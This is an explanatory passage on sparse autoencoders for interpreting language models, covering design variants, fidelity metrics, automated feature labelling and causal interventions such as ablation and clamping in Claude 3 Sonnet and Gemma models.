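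Researchers have also differed on whether the encoder and decoder should share weights. Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions for both, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ and found that they diverged during training. Their dictionary had three latents for different kinds of base64, a way of writing data as text. The latents had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions were further apart, which made the latents easier to distinguish. Gao and colleagues and the Gemma Scope 2 team start with matching encoder and decoder directions and let them diverge during training.

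Some latents also stop activating during training. Once a latent outputs zero on every input, the ReLU passes no gradient back to it and it can't recover. Bricken and colleagues resampled these dead latents at four points in training. Each time, they identified the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then drew input vectors at random, favouring those that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, and gave each dead latent one of these vectors as its new direction. They set its encoder weights to a fifth of the usual length so that it would fire only weakly at first. Resampling made more of the dictionary usable, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss.

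### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also makes the activations too small. Suppose that one feature is present with a true strength of 1 and its latent has exactly the right direction. If the latent's activation is z, the reconstruction error is (1 − z)² and the penalty is λz, so the loss is

(1 − z)² + λz

The loss (1 − z)² + λz has slope −2(1 − z) + λ, which is zero at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at an activation of 0.9, where it equals 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. At the correct activation of 1, the loss is 0.2, so training pushes the activation below its correct value.

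For a feature of strength s, the same calculation gives s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Every feature that stays active loses the same amount, so weaker ones lose a larger fraction of their strength. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 10 becomes 9.9, a strength of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. A larger λ gives a sparser code but more shrinkage.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in trained autoencoders by keeping each one's active latents and decoder fixed and recomputing the latents' strengths to give the best reconstruction. For the standard design, the strengths rose on average, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down. The correction closed only part of the gap to their own design, so the standard autoencoders must also have activated worse latents or learned worse directions.

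### What the later designs repair

Gated sparse autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and other researchers proposed in 2024, use one calculation to determine which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly, whereas a ReLU does both at once. The sparsity penalty applies to the first calculation, so it no longer pulls down the estimated strengths. However, the encoder is more complicated, and the researcher still has to find a good λ by trial and error.

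The TopK design, which Gao and colleagues adapted from a 2013 method, drops the sparsity penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. It computes all the dot products, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly by choosing k.

We can illustrate the difference with a dictionary of four latents in a two-dimensional layer. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the encoder uses the same directions, and b_pre is zero. The input is x = (2, 0.3). For the ReLU version, we set b_enc to −0.2 for every latent, which is the shrinkage that λ = 0.4 would produce.

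| | ReLU | TopK with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products | 2, 0.3, −2, −0.3 | 2, 0.3, −2, −0.3 |
| After adding b_enc | 1.8, 0.1, −2.2, −0.5 | not used |
| Latent activations | 1.8, 0.1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Reconstruction | (1.8, 0.1) | (2, 0) |
| Squared error | 0.08 | 0.09 |

TopK gets almost the same error with one active latent instead of two. It reconstructs the strong feature at full strength but omits the weak one.

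TopK alone doesn't prevent dead latents. When Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2 million latents on GPT-2 without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died. They fixed most of this by starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents. This loss takes the error left by the normal reconstruction, x − x̂, and uses the few hundred dead latents with the highest dot products to reconstruct it. The error of this second reconstruction is added to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. This increases training compute by about 10%. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, a low share of dead latents shows that training has made use of the dictionary, but doesn't show that the live latents match the model's features.

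Another weakness of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or the key word in a legal argument. With k = 1, TopK would discard the 1.5 from the input (2, 1.5). BatchTopK, which Bussmann and other researchers introduced in 2024, applies the limit to a whole batch. If the batch contains (2, 1.5) and (0.4, 0.1) and the limit is an average of one latent per vector, BatchTopK keeps the two largest values overall. Both belong to the first vector, which it reconstructs perfectly, and the second gets no latents. The total squared error is 0.17, against 2.26 for ordinary TopK. However, a token's code now depends on which other tokens are in the batch, so after training researchers replace the rule with a fixed threshold.

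JumpReLU uses a threshold from the start, with a separate one learned for each latent in training. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and values below it become zero. With a threshold of 1, the input (2, 1.5) keeps both strengths in full, whatever else is in the batch. McDougall and colleagues combine this with a penalty on the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target. As with any count, the true gradient is almost always zero, so they use an approximate gradient, calculated as if the jump were spread over a narrow band whose width is another setting to choose. JumpReLU also lets them penalise latents that fire too often, and with a strong enough penalty they eliminated all latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens.

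As a dictionary grows, training can split a general latent into many specific ones, or leave gaps in it where a more specific latent fires instead (feature absorption). Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and other researchers introduced in 2025, address this by nesting small dictionaries inside a large one. For example, the first 2,000 latents might have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 8,000, then all 32,000, with the three errors added together. The early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, which favours general concepts. However, training has to compute several reconstructions, and the full dictionary tends to reconstruct activations a little less accurately than one trained only at full width.

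Researchers disagree about which of these designs reconstructs best. Gao and colleagues found TopK best overall in their comparison, while McDougall and colleagues call JumpReLU a slight improvement on the alternatives, but each team had helped develop the design it favored. Gao and colleagues also found that the newer designs they tested, including Gated, clearly improved on the original ReLU design. Gemma Scope 2 combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training.

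### Measuring fidelity

Greater sparsity tends to reduce reconstruction accuracy, so researchers report both. They measure sparsity with L0, the average number of latents active per input vector. In the worked example, L0 was 2 for the ReLU version and 1 for the TopK version.

The usual measure of accuracy is explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x_mean‖²)

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, x_mean. If the average squared error is 50 for that guess and 10 for the autoencoder, the explained variance is 0.8. Some papers instead report the remaining 0.2, as the fraction of variance unexplained.

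Explained variance treats every part of the activation as equally important, but the model's later layers may depend heavily on a small component of it. A more direct test is to replace x with x̂ at the chosen layer as the model runs and measure how much its next-token prediction loss rises. McDougall and colleagues found that this rise was consistently larger for the residual stream than for the outputs of the MLP and attention layers, although the unexplained variance was about the same. For some of their autoencoders, they added a short final round of training that directly reduces the change the replacement causes in the model's predictions.

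Papers often convert the rise in loss into a percentage of loss recovered, using the loss when the activations are replaced with zeros as a baseline. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and reaches 12 with zeros. The reconstruction then recovers (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2.0) = 98% of the loss. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, because replacing the residual stream with zeros destroys the model. The 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%. They also estimated that a language model trained from scratch would need 10% of GPT-4's training compute to match the loss of GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in. By that standard, the reconstruction was missing a good deal of what GPT-4 had learned.

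Perfect scores on both sparsity and reconstruction accuracy wouldn't prove that a dictionary had found meaningful features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with a direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every input exactly using one active latent, but each latent would represent only a single point in activation space.

### Scaling up

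The GPT-4 autoencoder was part of a study of how reconstruction improves with autoencoder size. It had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens, with its weights split into 512 parts across many processors. Only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with about 65% of the 34 million latents in an autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls as a power law in the amount of compute, except for the smallest autoencoders. They fitted a two-part formula to the GPT-4 results for autoencoders trained until they stopped improving. One part shrinks as the number of latents grows, and the other depends only on k, the number of latents active at once. Under this formula with k = 32, increasing the number of latents from 131,072 to about 16.8 million reduces the unexplained share of the variance from 0.42 to 0.30,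 and no number of latents would bring it below 0.20. These figures are somewhat extrapolated, because Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train the largest autoencoder until it stopped improving.

The remaining error is relevant to the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. Increasing k lowers this error, so part of it may come from allowing too few active latents. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may also contain other kinds of structure, or noise. The fit doesn't separate these sources of error. Gao and colleagues also found that, for a given k, larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

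The amount of data needed is less clear. In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop falling grew roughly as n^0.65, so doubling the number of latents required about 1.6 times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues note that this can't continue forever, since each latent would eventually be trained on almost no examples. Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under simplified assumptions, the number of examples needed to identify the true dictionary grows at least with the square of its size, so doubling the dictionary takes at least four times the data. The two results are compatible, because the error can level off long before there is enough data to identify the correct directions.

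More recent open work has used its computing power to cover more of the model rather than to train a single enormous dictionary. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, with autoencoders trained on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each site gets dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, each at two levels of sparsity, which comes to 744 autoencoders for the 62 layers of the largest model. Four selected layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries with about a million latents. That is far fewer than the 16 million of 2024, but anyone can download them and use them to follow a computation from layer to layer. McDougall and colleagues are more excited about using existing designs than inventing new ones, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that the team has deprioritized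 fundamental research on such tools.

Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders and crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its latents describe what the layer computes rather than what the residual stream contains at one point. Some versions add a direct linear path from input to output, so the latents account for the nonlinear part. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations at several layers or in several models. It is meant for features that persist through the network, which separate autoencoders would have to learn again at every layer.

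## Interpretable features reported in language models

A newly trained dictionary is a list of unnamed directions. To name a latent, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the language model and the autoencoder, collects passages where the latent is active, and describes what they have in common. The description is a guess, so the researcher tests it on passages that weren't used to write it. People did much of this by hand for the first dictionaries. That is impossible with thousands or millions of latents, so language models now write and test most of the descriptions.

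### Simulation scoring

The first automated test of descriptions was simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for neurons. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to latents. They recorded each latent's activation on every token in 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, then rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, along with the rescaled values, and asked it to explain when the latent fires.

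They then gave GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten other fragments without the activation values. Five of these fragments activated the latent strongly and five were chosen at random. GPT-3.5 predicted the latent's activation on each token, and the latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means the explanation did not help GPT-3.5 predict the activations.

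Suppose a latent has activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2 on the words "in early March or spring". With the description "names of months", the simulator might predict 10 for "March" and 0 for the other words. The correlation is 0.97, so missing the weak activation on "spring" barely lowers the score. With the description "seasons", it might predict 10 for "spring" and 0 for the rest. The correlation is then 0, even though the latent fires on "spring", because strong activations dominate the score.

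Cunningham and colleagues published results for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. The order of latents is arbitrary, so these five were not chosen for how well they turned out.

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
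| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The second description is so vague that it would fit almost any verb. The scores also depend on the choice of test fragments. They fell considerably when the researchers used only random fragments, partly because a small random sample seldom contains strong activations.

### Detection scoring

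Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with simpler questions. They recorded each latent's activations over 10 million tokens of text, then showed an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and asked it to describe the latent. In detection scoring, a scorer model reads the description and a set of new passages, half of which activate the latent, and must identify the ones that do. The score is the share of passages it classifies correctly, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

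In fuzzing, a variant of detection, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. The two tests catch different mistakes. If a latent fires on "the" only in mathematical writing, the description "the word 'the'" can score well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token. It should score worse on detection because nearly every English passage contains the word.

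Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection scoring for 100,000 latents costs about $590 with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation and $18,700 for the token-by-token form. Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million latents. Detection seems to lose little accuracy compared with simulation. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted their passages, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

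A high detection score can still overstate the quality of a description, because the latent is active in half the test passages, whereas a typical latent is active in fewer than one in 10,000 passages of ordinary text. Suppose a scorer is right 90% of the time, both on passages that activate the latent and on those that don't. Given a million ordinary passages, 100 of which activate the latent, it will find 90 of the 100 but also wrongly select 99,990 others. Fewer than one in a thousand of the passages it selects would therefore activate the latent.

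### Why the strongest examples mislead

A latent's name has lower precision if the latent fires on text that doesn't fit the name, and lower recall if the latent doesn't fire on some text that does. Bricken and colleagues measured both for a latent that responds to Arabic script, which is one of the few properties that a short program can check for, because Arabic letters have their own character codes.

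Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens in the data, but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active. This share rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. Someone who looked at only the twenty strongest examples would have called it an Arabic script latent and missed its weak activations on other tokens.

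The strongest examples are even less useful for measuring recall, since they include only text on which the latent fires. In a random sample, Bricken and colleagues found five places where their Arabic latent missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different latent fired in exactly those places. Where the tokenizer had split an Arabic letter into two tokens, the Arabic latent usually fired only on the second token.

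Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's predictions. That is reasonable for explaining the model's output, but less reassuring for using the latent as a detector. If every activation counted as a sign of Arabic, about a fifth of the detections would be false, and a lack of activation would not prove that there was no Arabic.

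One way to make a feature's description fit its weaker activations is to write it from examples across the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples were concise and specific, but less accurate on weaker activations. Descriptions from the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Researchers who both write and test descriptions using only the strongest examples, as was common, will miss the loss of accuracy on weaker activations.

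### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used dictionaries with twice as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, or 1,024 latents for Pythia-70M. They scored 150 latents per layer against four alternatives: random directions; the stream's own coordinates; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation; and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.

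The latents scored far higher in the early layers, but ICA had caught up by layer 4, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well there, or that late latents are easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the scoring does not measure. The residual stream's own coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected if they have no special meaning. In the MLP layers, many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but so many others were dead that sometimes fewer than half the latents in a dictionary twice as wide as the layer were active enough to score.

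Bricken and colleagues had more success with the MLP activations of their one-layer model. Of the 4,096 latents in their main dictionary, they set aside 168 dead ones and 292 that fired on less than one token in a million. A co-author then rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid judging only by the strongest examples, the rater scored separate parts of the activation range, 412 in all from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0 and the median latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Because the rating was blind, bias is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

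In one test, Anthropic's Claude described each latent from its activations, then used the description to guess which next tokens the latent makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. The test is strict because the descriptions came only from text that activates the latent, not from its effect on predictions.

A one-layer model does little more than relate tokens to their immediate context, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of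 the variance.

Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, described 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations on new text. Its predictions were again much more accurate for the latents on average. Most of the latents that the team checked in the smallest dictionary also did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

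Paulo and colleagues likewise found that neurons scored well below latents, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. Goodfire later reported more favourable results for neurons, in 2026, but it used a different model and test, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap in the earlier studies may partly reflect how hard neurons were to describe with the methods of the time.

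The Claude dictionaries were also far from complete. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues checked for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and traced such gaps to how often a concept is mentioned. In each dictionary, a concept had about an even chance of getting its own latent if its frequency was close to one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents for an even chance.

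A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own if other latents represent it in combination. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but someone searching the dictionary would not find a single latent for it.

### Kinds of feature

The simplest latents respond to particular tokens. Cunningham and colleagues examined one whose strong activations are nearly all on apostrophes and whose weaker ones include other punctuation. It doesn't fire on every apostrophe, because two other latents respond to those in words like "we'll" and "don't". In one of the larger dictionaries for the one-layer model, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Claude 3 Sonnet also has latents that fire on a particular position in a list, such as the third item, whether the items are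 numbers, letters or names. They don't fire on the first line of a set of lists, perhaps because the model can't yet detect that the text consists of lists.

Many of the Claude latents respond to people, countries and places. One that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge became famous because Sonnet described itself as the bridge when researchers fixed the latent at a very high value. To test whether the latent matched its label, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate the text at about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for a clear match. The strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones included mentions of other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The latents for countries often fire on descriptions of a country as well as on its name.

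Latents for topics cover a wider range of text. One responds to transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. It also activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. These weak activations may count as mistakes or as distant examples of the same idea, a passage from one side to the other, depending partly on how broadly the latent is named.

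Templeton and colleagues examined a latent for code errors especially carefully. They first saw it fire on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire when they put "rihgt" into an English sentence about street directions, which suggests that it does not detect typing errors in general. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid arguments to a function, so it was not limited to typing errors in code. They concluded that the latent represents many kinds of coding error, though they had not shown that it covers all of them.

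Other latents correspond to abstract ideas, some of them relevant to safety, such as deception, flattery, power-seeking and concealing one's strength. One responds to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside, so "software backdoors" would be too narrow a name. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into such latents. A model can learn to represent lying from text about lies, which does not mean that it lies. The team also found many of these latents by writing prompts about the topic and checking which latents fired, so the examples don't show how common such latents are.

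Some latents respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, so they cannot be recognising only particular tokens. The team gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. In every language, the bridge latent had the highest average activation. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Because some latents fire strongly on many pictures regardless of content, the researchers discarded every latent that also fired on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The bridge latent ranked first among those that remained.

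*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports latents in the small open model Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly on one language. Two of them respond to English, one to conversational and narrative fragments and the other to formal or factual writing. The median detection and fuzzing scores were 0.75 and 0.76. Latents that concentrated on fewer languages tended to score higher.

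### Labels at scale and newer models

Outsiders could not train dictionaries on Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights. In 2024 Google released Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it the first large open suite of sparse autoencoders. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* explains that people can explore Gemma Scope's latents without writing code by using Neuronpedia, a website that shows each latent's examples and label. Paulo and colleagues published descriptions of the latents in several of these dictionaries and in two trained on Llama 3.1 8B, which have 262,000 latents each.

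The quality of such labels varies widely. Paulo and colleagues show the labels for a random selection of latents active in one ordinary sentence. One label, for feminine pronouns and nouns that indicate a woman, scores 0.95 on detection. Another, which lists nouns for people, places, ideas and organisations "with varied applications and contexts", scores 0.68 and gives little indication of when its latent will fire.

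McDougall and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, with a test much like detection. Latents that fire rarely were slightly more interpretable than those that fire often. Dictionary width and the number of active latents had little effect. In earlier work, Cunningham and colleagues also found similar scores across dictionary sizes, but Paulo and colleagues found higher scores in larger dictionaries, and Gao and colleagues reported that their own measures of feature quality generally improved with size. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a latent's quality.

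In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to forecast events that were already in its training data, as if it were answering before they happened. They then looked for Gemma Scope 2 latents that were more active either when the model kept to what people knew at the time or when it revealed the real outcome. They dropped one candidate, labelled "dates like 2023" on Neuronpedia, because all their questions came from 2022 and 2023, so it probably reflected the choice of questions. Of the five latents they kept, one labelled "years and dates" was associated with keeping to what was known at the time, and one labelled "dates and years" with revealing the outcome. These labels are too similar for a reader to work out from them which latent had which association.

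Dictionaries now exist for several other model families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* adds a suite for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It concludes from the growing number of suites that interpretable latents reflect how language models in general organise information. However, the models learn from similar kinds of text, which could explain some of the similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a study whose title states that automated interpretability metrics "do not distinguish trained and random transformers". A random transformer has learned nothing, so a good score alone doesn't show that a latent corresponds to something the model learned.

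Most of the evidence also concerns properties that are easy to see in the text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) notes this and examines whether latents capture anything deeper about a model's behaviour. A latent that fires on "therefore" and "it follows that" could easily be labelled "logical reasoning" from its strongest examples. It would also get a good detection score, since passages of reasoning often contain those words, even if it had no part in how the model reached its conclusions.

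## Whether the model uses the features

Three claims about a latent and a concept are easy to confuse. The first is that the latent correlates with the concept, meaning it tends to be active when the concept is present. The second is that the concept is decodable, meaning a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples) can detect it from the activation vector. The third is that the model's output depends on the latent's direction, so changing the activation along that direction changes the prediction.

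A latent can correlate perfectly with a concept without affecting the model's output, as in this small example based on one by Guo, Li and Chen in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). Suppose a layer holds two numbers, both 1 in text about Turkey and both 0 elsewhere, and later layers read only the second. A latent with direction (1, 0) correlates perfectly with Turkey, and a probe on the first number decodes Turkey without error. But removing the latent changes only the first number, so the output stays the same. Ordinary text can't reveal this, because the two numbers never differ until someone intervenes.

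Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in real models. Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403.

They picked that example afterwards as an illustration, but the results across four models agree with it. A linear probe correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the answer's probability in only 17–35% of cases, while the model's gradients did so in 91–97%. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because it read only the last token, where many latents never fire, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

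### Ablation, patching and clamping

Let d be a latent's decoder direction, with length 1, and z its activation. To intervene, a researcher chooses a new activation z′ and changes the activation vector x to

x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

The common interventions differ only in the choice of z′.

| Intervention | New activation z′ |
|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 |
| Mean-ablation | The latent's average activation on a reference set of texts |
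| Patching | The latent's activation on a different prompt |
| Clamping | A constant that the researcher chooses |

Steering is the broader term, and also covers adding a fixed multiple of d to x, whatever z was.

### The cost of the autoencoder

Changing z and passing the decoded result to the next layer also discards the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.

Suppose x = (2, 1, 0.3). Latent A has direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 2, latent B has direction (0, 1, 0) and activation 1, and no latent represents the third coordinate. The reconstruction is (2, 1, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 0.3). Later layers compute one token's score as x₁ + 5x₃, so B has no effect on that score.

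| | Score with the error kept | Score with the error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3.5 | 2 |
| A removed | 1.5 | 0 |
| B removed | 3.5 | 2 |

In both columns, removing A lowers the score by 2 and removing B doesn't change it. But someone who compares the original model's 3.5 with the 2 at the bottom right will mistake the autoencoder's 1.5-point drop for an effect of removing B.

The columns match here only because the score is linear. If the later layers also subtract 3 and apply a ReLU, removing A with the error kept lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. With the error dropped, the output is 0 both before and after removing A, so A seems to have no effect. Keeping the error is safer because it leaves the rest of the activation exactly as it would normally be in the model.

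The offset can be large. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 25 to 40. In an ablation that dropped the error and used the original model as its baseline, that whole increase would count as the latent's effect, even if the latent did nothing. The offset can also be negative. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that lower the loss by about 0.2. With such a reconstruction, if removing a latent raised the loss by 0.15, the same ablation would show a drop of about 0.05.

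Templeton and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the reconstruction error back unchanged. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers vision models by amplifying the active latents, decoding them, and using only the difference from the unamplified reconstruction.

### Patching names in a sentence

Cunningham and colleagues used patching to measure how many latents carry one piece of information. In their task, indirect object identification, Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model has to supply "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the latents' activations at layer 11. They then patched these into the run on the original sentence, adding one latent at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions still differed from its predictions for the Vanessa version. They used a search over 50 examples to order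 the latents, with the most helpful first.

The sparse dictionary needed fewer patches than the directions from principal component analysis to get equally close. Its edits were also smaller, so its advantage didn't come from making larger edits. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

However, the sparser dictionaries could not get as close to the target, no matter how many latents were patched. Patching every latent gives the Vanessa reconstruction plus the error from the Bob sentence, so any information about the name that is in the error does not change. The experiment also covers only one task, chosen because researchers already understood it well.

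### Clamping latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In one of their clamping experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge by holding the bridge latent at ten times its highest activation in the training data, at every token. Anthropic then put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's post *Golden Gate Claude*, when someone asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

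The code-error latent gives stronger evidence that the model uses it, because raising and lowering it had opposite effects. When the latent was set to three times its maximum, Sonnet predicted an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, Sonnet predicted the output a faulty program would have produced without its bug. With a slightly longer prompt, it also rewrote the function correctly, though this depended on the details of the prompt. Sonnet would be unlikely to fix a typing mistake if the change to the latent had merely damaged the model.

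Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents outside their normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a latent normally fires together with related ones, while clamping changes only that latent. When they clamped a latent to about a hundred times its maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

The model's behaviour when a latent is clamped to ten times its maximum activation is a poor guide to the latent's ordinary role. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effects of steering fairly well up to a latent's highest observed activation, but badly for most latents at five times that level. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* adds that most of the Golden Gate latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Clamping the latent does not establish what it does on those tokens.

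Ablation avoids extreme values because it removes only what is already there. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents whose removal most reduced the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" responded to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Activation alone would not have identified all five, since the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active and the California latent the 97th. When they asked about the team's biggest rival instead, removing the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as one would expect.

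The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked. Across it and one other prompt, a latent's activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with its ablation effect. Attribution, which multiplies the activation by the gradient of the output along d, had a correlation of 0.81 with the ablation effect.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for networks of latents that together produce a behaviour, such as choosing "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and treated each latent and each reconstruction error vector as a node. They estimated each node's effect from gradients, kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold as the circuit, and mean-ablated the rest.

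They measured the circuit's faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's average preference for the correct verb with the circuit alone (C), everything ablated (∅), or the full model (M). If these are 3, 0 and 4, the faithfulness is 0.75. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

That comparison overstates how well the latents do, because a single error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Performance collapsed when the residual-stream error nodes were removed. But ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance even with all the errors in place, so the errors alone were not enough for the task.

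Marks and colleagues then tested whether people could use the latents' meanings to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The circuit behind its answers had 67 latents. They inspected each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, many of them related to gender, and set those to zero. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

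| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should have an accuracy near 50% on it. The edited classifier came close to this without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, and its accuracy on profession rose sharply. This is good evidence that the latents' names were informative, because a random choice of 55 latents would also have removed about 82% of the ones useful for profession.

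### Controls for large pushes

Moving a model's activations far enough in almost any direction changes its behaviour, so researchers judge the effect of steering along a latent's direction against that of steering equally far in random directions. For example, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steered models between Chinese and English without an autoencoder, found that random steering noticeably shifted some larger Qwen models towards English.

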